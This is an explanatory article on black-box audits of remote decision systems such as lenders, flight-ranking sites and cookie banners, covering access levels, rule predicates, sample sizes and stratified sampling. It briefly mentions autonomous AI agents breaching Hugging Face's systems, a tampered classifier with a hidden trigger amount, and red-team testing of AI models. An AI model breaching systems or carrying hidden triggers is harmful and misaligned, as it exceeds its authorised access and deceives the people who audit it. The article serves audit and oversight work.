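# Reproducible black-box audits of remote decision-making algorithms

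## What a black-box audit is and what the auditor can see

An algorithm audit is an independent check of how an automated system behaves, made to hold the system's operator to account. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, employers to screen candidates, and travel sites to rank flights. These organisations rarely publish their code or data, so an outside auditor usually has to send the system inputs, record the outputs and draw conclusions from the pairs. This is a black-box audit, in which the auditor can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see the code, weights or training data.

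The idea is older than machine learning. In 1956 Edward Moore published thought experiments on finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of internal states and emit symbols as they go. According to *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996), Moore was the first to study what an experimenter can conclude about the inside of such a machine from its inputs and outputs. Later results showed that if a machine has r distinct states, an input of r − 1 symbols is enough to tell any two of them apart (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Automata, experiments with*). But if the number of states is unknown, no algorithm can identify the machine in every case, because a larger machine can produce the same outputs as a smaller one for as long as the experiment lasts. This limit still applies to modern auditors, who can draw a general conclusion from a system's answers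 only if they assume something about what the system could contain.

Audits of commercial and public systems became common much later. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 of them, including 25 of search engines, 12 of advertising and 8 of recommendation systems. The methods included scraping a system's answers directly, running scripts that imitate users (sock puppets) and hiring people to submit queries. Bandy found that researchers had seldom audited code, even though a growing number of influential algorithms were open source.

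### The provider, the users and the auditor

A lender might decide on loans through a website. An applicant enters their income, existing debts, employment history and the sum wanted, and the site returns "approve" or "refuse". Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, write such a target algorithm as a function A from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. Here X contains every form an applicant could complete, and Y contains 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. To make one query, the auditor picks a form x from X, submits it as any customer would, and records the decision A(x).

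The letter A stands for the whole system. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's 2026 doctoral thesis on audits of providers that may deceive, distinguishes the trained model from the pipeline around it, which often includes filters and business rules. The lender's site might reject incomplete forms, pass the rest to a model that estimates the chance of repayment, and then refuse everyone under 21 regardless of the estimate. Applicants receive the combined result, so that is normally the right thing to audit. However, the auditor cannot tell from a refusal alone which part of the pipeline produced it.

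In Godinot's account, an audit has three parties. The provider hosts the system and answers the queries; it may have built the model or bought it from another company. The users benefit from the system's decisions or bear their consequences, and they include people who never sent a request, such as a person whom a lender scores before mailing out offers. The auditor may be a journalist, a regulator, an auditing firm or a group of users, and acts for people who lack the means to run a full test whenever they suspect a problem. Auditors tend to query the system directly. Collecting users' own records of what the system told them would be easier, but privacy and computing costs get in the way.

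### Levels of access and interaction

What an auditor can test depends on what the provider discloses and on how the auditor may ask for it. Godinot grades disclosure separately for the predictions, the model and the data, so an auditor may know a good deal about one and nothing about another. Applied to the lender, the levels look like this:

| Object | What the provider discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
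| Predictions | Decisions only | "Refuse" |
| | Scores | An estimated 0.38 chance of repayment |
| | Explanations | "Your debts are too high for your income" |
| Model | Model class | A decision tree at most eight levels deep |
| | Weights | The fitted numbers inside that tree |
| | Training objective | The error that training tried to minimise |
| Data | Aggregate statistics | The share of past loans in each age group |
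| | Training data | Past applications and repayment records |
| | User logs | Applications and decisions since launch |

The forms of interaction run from passive receipt to full possession:

| Interaction | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Receive a case, or the decision on it, that the provider's side draws at random |
| Conditional sampling | Name a subset, such as applicants under 30, and receive a random case from it |
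| Query | Choose any input and receive the answer |
| Full access | Hold the entire dataset and the model's weights |

Under Godinot's strict definition, the auditor in a black-box audit chooses queries freely but sees only the resulting decisions. Other writers distinguish degrees of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access grey-box when the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer, and white-box when the auditor can inspect the whole model and retrain it. They call access to documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results outside-the-box access.

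Logged cases contain only what past applicants happened to send, but an auditor with query access can also submit two forms that differ in a single entry, or a form of a kind that no customer has yet filled in. The distinction matters under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for historical data and allow test data only when the historical data are too few for a statistically significant result. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor who has to use test data needs at least query access to the tool.

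### What the answers can measure

Some properties describe A as a function from inputs to outputs. They include fairness between groups, accuracy, and robustness, which is the stability of a decision under small changes to the input. An auditor can estimate these properties from A's answers, though more access can reduce the work required.

The fairness measure that auditors of binary decisions use most simply is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If G marks the group to which an applicant X belongs, then

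gap = P(A(X) = 1 | G = 1) − P(A(X) = 1 | G = 0).

Godinot keeps the sign, which shows the group that the system favours; other researchers take the absolute value. Suppose the auditor sends the lender 800 applications, 400 from each group, with these (invented) results:

| | Higher incomes: approved / sent | Lower incomes: approved / sent | All: approved / sent | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
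| Group 1 | 200 / 250 | 60 / 150 | 260 / 400 | 65% |
| Group 0 | 104 / 130 | 108 / 270 | 212 / 400 | 53% |

The gap is 0.65 − 0.53 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. But within each income band, the classifier approves both groups at the same rate, 80% for higher incomes and 40% for lower ones. If the auditor had sent 200 applications of each income type from each group, both approval rates would have been 60% and the gap zero. The gap therefore depends on both the classifier and the population of applicants. An auditor who reports it has to state which population the audit set (the inputs behind the conclusion) represents, but outsiders seldom know the real mix of a provider's users.

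An auditor can measure demographic parity with only the decisions and each applicant's group membership. Equalized odds, another common measure, compares the groups' approval rates among people with the same true outcome, here those who would repay and those who would default. Measuring equalized odds or accuracy therefore also requires the true outcomes. An auditor who sends invented applications has no repayment records to compare with the decisions.

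A black-box auditor cannot determine most properties of the training process. Godinot gives the example of privacy. How well a training procedure protects the people in its data depends on the procedure itself, so testing it requires access to the training pipeline. Two lenders could train on different records, with different objectives, and arrive at classifiers that agree on every possible application form, and no set of queries could then distinguish them. Cen and Alur describe the converse problem, that one training set can yield many models with different behaviour, so an auditor who sees only the data cannot tell how the deployed system acts.

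A developer's choices and intentions are similarly hard to see from outside. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider who queried the feed might have noticed that angry posts ranked high, but would have had to guess the rule.

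### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that auditors cannot try every possible input, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter and miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. If somebody had tampered with the lender's classifier so that it approved any request for exactly 7,313 euros, a test set of ordinary applications would almost certainly miss the flaw. Auditors who have a neural network's weights can compute how each change to an input affects the output, and use this to search for failures far more efficiently. Casper and colleagues add that, in general, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black box without further assumptions, a limit that the work on automata had already found.

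Their other objections are about interpreting the results. The findings depend on which queries the auditor chooses, and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Black-box methods for explaining single decisions often fail to identify what caused them. Finding a failure also doesn't help the developer much in fixing it, because retraining on the bad cases may not remove the cause.

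Much of their evidence comes from image classifiers and large language models, which accept a vast range of inputs. A loan form with twenty fields allows far fewer, so exotic inputs are somewhat less of a concern there, but hidden exceptions and unexplained refusals are still as much of a concern.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box access leaves some things hidden, but defend it as the minimum that every auditor should have. It provides evidence about the system in use, which training data or a description of the architecture cannot do. The auditor can also test situations before they arise, and can reuse the same test after the provider replaces the model, provided that inputs and outputs keep their form. Cen and Alur also claim that the answers must match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the provider treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's.

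The most direct measurements come from Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, adjusting the training so that the classifiers' demographic parity gaps varied widely. They also trained neural networks, with about 500 to 200,000 parameters, to act as auditors and estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Some auditor networks received only the classifier's decisions, others also received its raw scores, and others received its internal layers. For this task, extra queries and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

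The result reversed when the task was to catch manipulation. With 1,500 further classifiers, the artificial auditor had to judge whether a reported answer was the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input, and access to the internal layers was decisive. The exact trade-offs may not carry over to a real lender, because the classifiers were small and artificial and a cleverer audit method might do better with the same resources. The pattern still fits the arguments on both sides. An auditor who can trust the answers and wants an average over many ordinary cases can make up for shallow access with more queries. More queries are a poor substitute for deeper access when the auditor is looking for a rare failure, the cause of a decision or a false answer.

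Outside auditors still rely on black-box audits mainly because they have little choice. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports in its survey of auditors that internal teams typically have white-box access, regulators and trusted third parties have something in between, and independent researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have black-box access. Competition is also making companies less open about their data and models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even third-party access at the leading AI developers is at the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries.

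Providers may withhold access because they fear leaks of trade secrets. Casper and colleagues add that closer inspection could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which would damage the provider's reputation and possibly create legal liability. The law sometimes lets providers withhold information. California's privacy act, for example, does not require a business to disclose trade secrets in its risk assessments. Some auditors also prefer not to announce themselves, so they cannot get special access.

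Auditors invited in by a company do not always get better access. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved, which black-box auditors normally assume they can do.

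### Two kinds of audit and four phases

How the auditor uses the answers depends on whether there is a stated rule to check. Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of a flight-search site. If the site says it ranks flights by price, the auditor can run a predicate audit, which they call a "Bobby" audit after the British policeman. The auditor searches repeatedly and looks for a more expensive flight ranked above a cheaper one. If the site promises only to rank by "relevance", the auditor has no such rule to test and needs an exploratory audit, or "Sherlock" audit. The auditor then collects many rankings and tries to work out, often using a local imitation of the algorithm, whether price, duration, stopovers or the airline explains the order.

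Godinot divides the work into four phases, and remarks that the programming may be the easiest part.

1. In reconnaissance, the auditor gathers first signs of trouble from complaints, news reports or the provider's own disclosures. Several refused applicants from one district might complain about the lender.
2. In systematization, the auditor turns the suspicion into a specific question, with a metric, a threshold and an audit set. For the lender, the question might be whether the demographic parity gap between two groups exceeds 5 percentage points among applicants who resemble the lender's real customers.
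3. In measurement, the auditor sends the queries, records the answers and may ask the provider for further information, such as what it has done to reduce bias.
4. In monitoring, the auditor keeps checking after the result is out, both to see whether the provider has corrected the fault and to notice when the model or the population of applicants has changed enough to call for a new study.

Mistakes in the early phases affect the final result. If the lender's auditor builds an audit set with the wrong mix of incomes, the measured gap will be wrong even if the measurement itself is flawless. Monitoring is the least developed of the four phases. Methods for detecting a changed model or a shifted population exist, but Godinot notes that researchers had not yet explored their use in audits.

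## Turning a rule into a predicate that queries can test

To run a predicate audit, the auditor needs a version of the rule that comes out either true or false for any set of recorded inputs and outputs. Le Merrer and colleagues write it as a logical formula L and build a short procedure around it:

1. State L in terms of inputs the auditor can send and outputs the auditor can record.
2. Choose an input, or several if the rule compares them.
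3. Send the inputs and record the answers.
4. Evaluate L on the inputs and answers.
5. If L is false, report the violation and stop. If L is true, go back to step 2, unless no untried inputs remain or the query budget has run out.

The second step can be the hardest. Airport names and travel dates are public, so anyone can write a flight search. An auditor testing a system that matches candidates with jobs needs realistic CVs, but real CVs belong to people with privacy rights, and using them can affect whether a court accepts the results. Benoit Rottembourg, who works on platform audits at the French research institute Inria, adds that the queries should represent the system's real activity and cover a wide range of behaviour, yet be few enough not to disrupt the platform. These aims conflict because queries that resemble ordinary traffic seldom reach unusual cases, and limiting the number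 of queries makes it harder to include both.

### The flight-ranking rule

For the flight-search site that promises to rank by price, let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be the flights in the order shown. The rule for any two of them is

L_cost(fᵢ, fⱼ): if i < j, then cost(fᵢ) ≤ cost(fⱼ).

In words, a flight listed before another costs no more than the other. The auditor searches for flights from Lyon to Lisbon on 12 March and receives this (invented) list:

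| Position | Flight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:10, one stop | €84 |
| 2 | 13:25, direct | €91 |
| 3 | 09:40, direct | €129 |
| 4 | 18:05, one stop | €93 |
| 5 | 21:15, one stop | €97 |
| 6 | 06:30, direct | €140 |

The first three flights increase in price, but the third costs €129 and the fourth €93, so L_cost is false for this pair. The auditor can stop here and report the search, the list and the two flights.

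An auditor can test whether a list breaks the rule by comparing only neighbouring flights, because if no flight costs more than the next one, the whole list is in order. Comparing all 15 pairs would reveal a second violation, since the third flight also costs more than the fifth. Both violations come from one misplaced flight, so the number of out-of-order pairs is a poor measure of how badly the site ranks.

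The formula allows two flights at the same price to appear in either order, but the auditor still has to define "cost". If the third flight's €129 price included €37 for a suitcase, and the other prices included no luggage, its basic fare would be €92 and the list would be in the correct order. The auditor also has to decide whether a paid advertisement at the top of the page is part of the ranking, and which price to use if a fare changes between the search and the booking page.

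### What it takes to refute a rule

L_cost applies to every list the site returns, so one list can refute it. Likewise, one advertisement shown to a user who declares an age under nine would break a rule against such advertising. A counterexample proves that violations occur but is weak evidence of how often they do. If an auditor stops at the first violation, and it appears on the fortieth search, 1 in 40 is an unreliable estimate of the violation rate because the result determined when the auditor stopped. An auditor who wants to report a rate should fix the number of searches beforehand and complete them all.

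Other rules concern pairs of inputs. A lender might have to give the same decision on two applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity. If a stands for everything else on the form, the rule is that A(a, white) = A(a, black) for every a. Le Merrer and colleagues compare this with the tests that anti-discrimination groups carry out at nightclub doors. A single decision cannot break the rule, but different decisions on a matched pair do, provided that the lender would give the same answer if the auditor sent the same form twice. A lender that ignores ethnicity but marks down certain postcodes would pass every test of this kind, because both forms in a pair carry the same postcode. Exploratory audits can also use paired tests to investigate what drives a decision.

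A limit on the demographic parity gap is a statistical rule, and no single application or pair can break it. In the earlier loan example, the lender approved 65% of 400 applications from one group and 53% of 400 from the other. If the auditor drew both sets at random from the populations of interest, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.65 × 0.35/400 + 0.53 × 0.47/400) ≈ 0.035,

and the 95% confidence interval is 12 ± 6.8 percentage points, or roughly 5.2 to 18.8. If the rule allows a gap of 5 points, the whole interval lies above the limit and the auditor can report a violation. If it allows 10 points, the result is inconclusive, even though the measured gap is 12. With only 100 applications from each group and the same approval rates, the margin would double and the auditor could not settle the 5-point rule either. The number of queries therefore has to suit the threshold.

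### An audit of consent cookies

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. European law requires the visitor's consent for cookies that the service doesn't strictly need, such as advertising cookies. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) tested whether websites recorded that consent accurately. The researchers could test this from outside because IAB Europe, an advertising industry body, had published a standard format for consent records. Anyone could decode a record found in the browser and see which purposes and advertisers the visitor had supposedly accepted.

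The researchers crawled 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 with banners that used the format. Their crawler opened each site, clicked on nothing and looked for a stored consent record. The rule was that no positive consent should exist before the visitor made a choice, and 141 sites, about 10%, broke it. On 560 sites in languages they could read, the researchers also examined the banners and tried to refuse. Of these, 38 offered no way to refuse, 236 had preselected options, and 27 stored full consent after an explicit refusal. In all, 304 of the 560 failed at least one test.

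In effect, the study ran a separate predicate audit on each website. For each of the 141 sites, the stored record is a counterexample, so no statistics are needed to show that the site broke the rule. The 10% figure describes the collection of websites studied, and it applies to other websites only so far as the collection resembles them. The remaining 1,285 sites didn't break the rule when the crawler visited, which is weaker evidence than a counterexample because they may have broken it at other times.

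Regulators now run similar tests. CNIL, the French data protection authority, inspected shein.com in August 2023 and found that the site placed advertising cookies as soon as visitors arrived, before they interacted with the cookie banner (*Cookies placed without consent*, 2025). It fined the retailer's Irish subsidiary 150 million euros for this and other breaches, including placing new cookies after a visitor clicked "Refuse all".

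The British regulator, ICO (2025), tested the country's top 1,000 websites against three rules: a site must not set advertising cookies before the user makes a choice, must not set them without consent, and must make refusing them as easy as accepting them. Without intervention, 415 sites passed. Another 564 passed after the regulator contacted them, and 21 were still failing. The results reflect each site's most recent test, and ICO plans to keep testing, partly because sites could return to their old practices.

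### When the audit finds no violation

If the auditor finds a violation, the input and the answer are enough to establish it. If the auditor tries every possible input and finds no violation, the rule holds, provided the system gives the same answer each time and hasn't changed during the audit. If the auditor finds no violation but hasn't tried every input, the rule may or may not hold. A loan form with five age bands, four kinds of employment, ten income bands and ten loan sizes allows only 2,000 applications, so an auditor might manage to send them all. But twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and Le Merrer and colleagues note that auditors of image classifiers may have only a few hundred queries.

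Most clean audits therefore end because the budget runs out. The auditor can then put an upper limit on how often violations occur, provided that the queries were independent random draws from a known distribution. Let p be the probability that a query from this distribution reveals a violation. Each query misses with probability 1 − p, so the probability of finding nothing in n queries is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

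For a 95% upper limit, the auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 300 this gives p ≈ 0.0099, just under 1%. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. It also notes that the rule of three can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. For the same reason, an auditor who finds no violations in 300 queries shouldn't report that the system breaks the rule being tested 1% of the time, because the true rate may be zero.

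Le Merrer and colleagues describe the usual guarantee after N clean queries as a probability of violation below 1/N. This is true of the sample, in which the observed rate is zero, but too strong as a conclusion about the target algorithm. The table gives the chance that 300 queries miss every violation, for several true rates:

| True violation rate | Chance of no violation in 300 queries |
|---|---|
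| 0.1% | 74% |
| 1/300, about 0.33% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A system that breaks the rule once in 300 queries on average would still show no violations in more than a third of 300-query audits. A clean audit of that size therefore gives only about 63% confidence that the violation rate is below 1/300. Reaching 95% confidence would take 898 clean queries.

The number of queries needed rises quickly as violations become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. To keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%, a tester needs 299 independent trials if the true rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. Kaur also gives a formula for how far a clean result should shift the tester's beliefs. Applied to an audit of 300 queries,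 it shows that a clean result is about 4.5 times as likely under a violation rate of 0.5% as under a rate of 1%, which is useful evidence for the lower rate. But a clean result is only about 1.16 times as likely under 0.05% as under 0.1%, so it tells the auditor almost nothing about which of those rates is right. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying the risk of AI agents, traces such zero-failure bounds back to 1934 and cites work from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure rate.

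The bound is also misleading if n counts the wrong unit. A flight search that returns ten results contains 45 pairs of flights, so 300 searches contain 13,500 pairs. Using n = 13,500 would be wrong because the same ranking code orders all the pairs in a list, and one fault can affect many of them. Counting searches, which gives n = 300, is safer. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method for evaluating AI systems, shows how much the unit matters. It found no false alarms among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each test condition gave 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%.

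Even whole searches may not be independent if the auditor writes them from a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of queries per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. With ten queries per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 queries provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur regards this as an approximation and recommends calculating the actual bound with a statistical model of the dependence.

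Finally, the limit applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the queries. If all 300 searches were for direct flights within France, the site could misplace every connecting flight to Asia without affecting the result. An auditor who reports "less than 1% of searches" therefore has to specify which kinds of searches the figure covers.

### From legal text to a formula

The flight site's promise was already almost a formula, but laws and policies often use terms that an auditor can't observe directly through queries. Le Merrer and colleagues contrast two rules for a video platform. "If the declared age is below nine, show no advertisements" is easy to turn into a testable predicate, because the auditor sets the declared age and can look for advertisements. The auditor can't do the same with "If the declared age is below nine, propose no shocking videos", because nothing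 in the output marks a video as shocking.

An auditor could replace the second rule with a testable one, such as "propose no video that three out of five trained reviewers call shocking". But the audit would then test the replacement rather than the original, and a platform could reasonably object to the choice of reviewers or the three-out-of-five threshold. The easy rule also needs some interpretation. For example, the auditor must decide whether the platform's promotion of its own subscription counts as an advertisement.

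Legal researchers have also turned consent rules into testable conditions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people must be able to refuse consent "without detriment". *Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?* (2020) translates this phrase into situations that a tester can observe, including a wall that blocks the site until the visitor accepts cookies and a site that denies access after a refusal. Requirements about wording are harder to automate. In *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, Santos and Rossi (2021) annotated about 400 banners by hand and judged that 61% stated their purposes too vaguely, with phrases such as "user experience enhancement". Another team could set a different threshold for vagueness and get a different percentage from the same banners.

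Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) made the most formal attempt in *Breaking the Illusion*. They studied web forms that ask for personal details, such as newsletter sign-ups, and worked with a legal expert to write nine consent requirements in Datalog, a programming language for logical rules. One rule forbids consent boxes that are ticked in advance. Another limits each box to one purpose, so a form breaks it by using a single box for accepting the privacy policy and receiving marketing emails. Three of the rules describe alternative ways to obtain valid consent, and the program reports a violation only if a form satisfies none of them. Across 5,823 websites, it found 3,384 violations, affecting 94.1% of the consent forms.

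The logic is exact, but its inputs may be wrong because they come from a language model that classifies the text on each form, for example by whether ticking a box means accepting or refusing emails. Li and colleagues report that the program detects 99.1% of violations, a figure that accounts for missed violations but not false alarms. The 94.1% figure also depends on a strict set of rules, one of which fails any form that doesn't mention how to withdraw consent.

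In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) excluded requirements that call for legal judgement and used one visible feature, a button to reject cookies, as a proxy for compliance. Using archived copies of websites from 30 European countries, they followed 2,479 sites that displayed a banner throughout the study period. The share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. This proxy shows change over time well, but a site with a reject button can still break the law in other ways, for example by ignoring clicks on the button.

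Their detection tool also makes mistakes. It is right 91.5% of the time when it flags a banner as lacking a reject button, and it finds 65.2% of the banners that lack one. In a sample containing 1,000 such banners, it would correctly flag about 652, miss about 348 and wrongly flag about 61 banners that have the button. Errors of this size may be tolerable in a study of trends, but they are more serious when one counterexample decides the verdict, because one misread page can make a compliant site fail the audit. The auditor should keep the original page and check every apparent violation by hand before reporting it.

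Even a precise formula can't settle what the law means. Dimova and colleagues report that European regulators disagree on whether "accept" and "reject" must appear on the same screen. The French authority has fined Google and Meta for not putting them together, while Italian guidance discourages offering both choices equally at the start. To compare countries, Dimova and colleagues used a test that accepts a reject button at any level. A banner with the button on its second screen would pass that test but could still bring a fine in France. Matte and colleagues call their findings "suspected violations" because only a court can give a final answer.

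### How metrics, thresholds and baselines change the verdict

Audits of search engines show how much the result can depend on the metric. Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021), in *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents*, sent 62 queries, half in English and half in Russian, to the video search pages of five engines. For English queries, Google's top ten results came from about six websites on average, while most of the other engines drew on two or three. YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company, supplied 34% of Google's English results but 87% of Bing's. Google looks the least biased of the Western engines on both measures, but it was also the only one of the five that never showed a video from YouTube's competitors Vimeo, Dailymotion or Rutube. An auditor who counted websites would therefore clear Google, while one who looked for those competitors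 would ask for an investigation. Urman and colleagues caution that the absence might be specific to their topics, which were mostly politics, history and conspiracy theories.

The verdict also depends on whether a rule applies to each list or to an average. Urman and colleagues regard the six websites per list as consistent with Google's declared principle that no more than two of the top results come from the same site. But if YouTube supplied 34% of the English results, it averaged more than three places in the top ten, so some lists must have contained more than two YouTube videos. The same data therefore violate the principle if it applies to every list.

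Le Merrer and colleagues suggest turning the diversity study into a predicate that requires one engine's diversity to be at least 0.6 times another's. Suppose an engine shows two different websites in its top ten. It passes against an engine that shows three, with a ratio of 0.67, but fails against Google, which shows six, with a ratio of 0.33. If the auditor lowers the threshold to 0.3, the engine passes both comparisons. The result therefore depends on the comparison engine and the threshold, and each version of the rule could sound reasonable in a report.

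Auditors who choose among such versions after seeing the answers can reach the verdict they prefer, even without meaning to. Testing many rules causes a similar problem. If an auditor checks twenty independent statistical rules, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false violation is 64% even when the system obeys them all. Kaur recommends that testers of AI models register their harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* registered its 20% tolerance for false alarms before the test. Its upper limit of 13.9% therefore passed, but the same clean result would have failed under a 10% tolerance.

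For the flight site, an advance plan might look like this:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Rule | No flight in a list costs more than the next one |
| Meaning of cost | The total price for one adult without checked luggage |
| Exclusions | Results that the site labels as advertisements |
| Inputs | 300 independent random draws from 1,560 routes and 60 departure dates |
| Unit | One search, however many flights it returns |
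| Stopping | Complete all 300 searches, even after a violation |
| Failed searches | Repeat once, then report them separately |
| Checking | Two people compare each apparent violation with the saved page |
| If a violation is confirmed | Report that the site breaks the rule, and estimate how often |
| If all 300 searches pass | Report a violation rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, for these routes and dates |

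The auditor may still notice something unexpected, such as a site that orders flights correctly by basic fare but not by total price. This belongs in the report as an observation, and a new set of searches can test it as a separate rule.

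## Choosing queries and deciding how many are enough

The plan for the flight site needed only 300 searches because it aimed to find a fault or bound how often faults occur. Measuring a demographic parity gap usually takes more queries because the auditor must estimate two approval rates. The simplest design is to draw applicants at random from the provider's users, submit their applications and compare the groups' approval rates. This requires no knowledge of the model, so it is a natural baseline for more elaborate designs.

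### The sample size for a demographic parity gap

Suppose the auditor sends n applications from each group and wants the measured gap to lie within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient n. If p is a group's true approval rate and p̂ is the rate among n independent random applicants, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

The sample size follows in four steps:

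1. The gap is off by less than ε if each group's rate is off by less than ε/2, so set t = ε/2.
2. Each rate then misses by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2).
3. To keep the chance that either rate misses below δ, allow each a chance of δ/2, which requires 2e^(−nε²/2) ≤ δ/2.
4. Solving for n gives n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(4/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 800 × ln 80 ≈ 3,505.6, so the auditor needs 3,506 applications from each group and 7,012 in all. Other targets give:

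| Largest error in the gap | Confidence | Queries per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 95% | 877 |
| 5 points | 95% | 3,506 |
| 5 points | 99% | 4,794 |
| 1 point | 95% | 87,641 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra queries, but halving the error takes four times as many. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses this design as its baseline and gives the number of queries as proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error.

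The formula is conservative because it allows for both rates being wrong by ε/2 in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference itself lowers the requirement to (1/ε²) ln(2/δ), or 1,476 per group. The normal approximation, which gave the margin of 6.8 points for 400 applications per group in the earlier loan example, lowers it to 769. This approximation can underestimate the number needed when approval rates are close to 0 or 100%, but Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rates and any sample size. That guarantee may justify the extra queries if the provider is likely to contest the result.

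All these figures assume independent draws and a system that stays the same during the audit. The system can still make individual decisions partly at random, because the approval rate still describes what applicants face. But if the lender replaces its model halfway through, the estimate averages the two models' approval rates and may not be accurate for either model.

### Small groups and stratified sampling

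If one group makes up 5% of users, an auditor who samples from the whole population needs about 70,000 applications to collect 3,506 from that group. More than 66,000 of them would come from the majority, far more than the auditor needs to estimate that group's approval rate precisely. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and choosing how many queries to make for each. Making 3,506 queries for each of the two groups brings the total back to 7,012.

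If 1,000 queries are drawn at random, about 50 come from the small group, and the 95% margin of error on the gap in approval rates is about 14 percentage points when both rates are near 50%. Splitting the same 1,000 queries evenly between the groups reduces the margin to about 6 points.

De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, compare random and equal allocation with a third method, Neyman sampling, which sends more queries where the answers vary more. For a parity gap, the best split is proportional to the standard deviation of the decisions in each group. If the approval rates were 50% and 5%, Neyman sampling would send 696 of 1,000 queries to the first group and 304 to the second. The margin of error would fall only from 4.8 points under equal allocation to 4.4. The auditor would also have to know the standard deviations beforehand,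 and for yes-or-no decisions these depend on the approval rates the audit is meant to measure. De Vos and colleagues therefore treat Neyman sampling as an ideal for comparison.

An auditor can also stratify by other characteristics, but has to weight the results. In the earlier loan example, sending equal numbers of higher-income and lower-income applications from each group produced a gap of zero. Weighting the two income bands by their real shares in each group restores the 12-point gap, because group 1's rate becomes 0.625 × 80% + 0.375 × 40% = 65% and group 0's becomes 0.325 × 80% + 0.675 × 40% = 53%.

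Outsiders seldom know these shares. *P2NIA* (2025), a study of privacy-preserving audits, shows that an auditor without the platform's data distribution gets a biased estimate. More queries only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value. The auditor can at least publish the result for each stratum, so that anyone who later learns the true shares can recalculate the gap.

### Several auditors sharing queries

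Different teams may audit the same system for different kinds of discrimination. De Vos and colleagues model this as m auditors who each have the same number of queries and measure the parity gap for one yes-or-no attribute, such as gender or race. The auditors can work alone, share their queries and answers afterwards, or share them and also agree in advance on what to send. In the last case, they divide the population into 2^m strata, one for each combination of attribute values, and plan their queries across all of them.

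De Vos and colleagues analysed these arrangements mathematically and tested them on three datasets: US census records, German credit applications, and ProPublica's records of criminal defendants scored by the COMPAS risk tool. Sharing generally improved accuracy. As more auditors shared their answers afterwards, the choice of sampling method mattered less. Planning together in advance sometimes made the estimates worse as the number of auditors grew.

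A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each attribute has a 10% minority, the attributes are independent, approval rates are near 50% everywhere, and each auditor has 1,000 queries. The standard error of each gap, in percentage points, is then:

| Auditors | Alone, with equal numbers from both groups | Sharing random samples | Planning equal numbers for every stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
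| 2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

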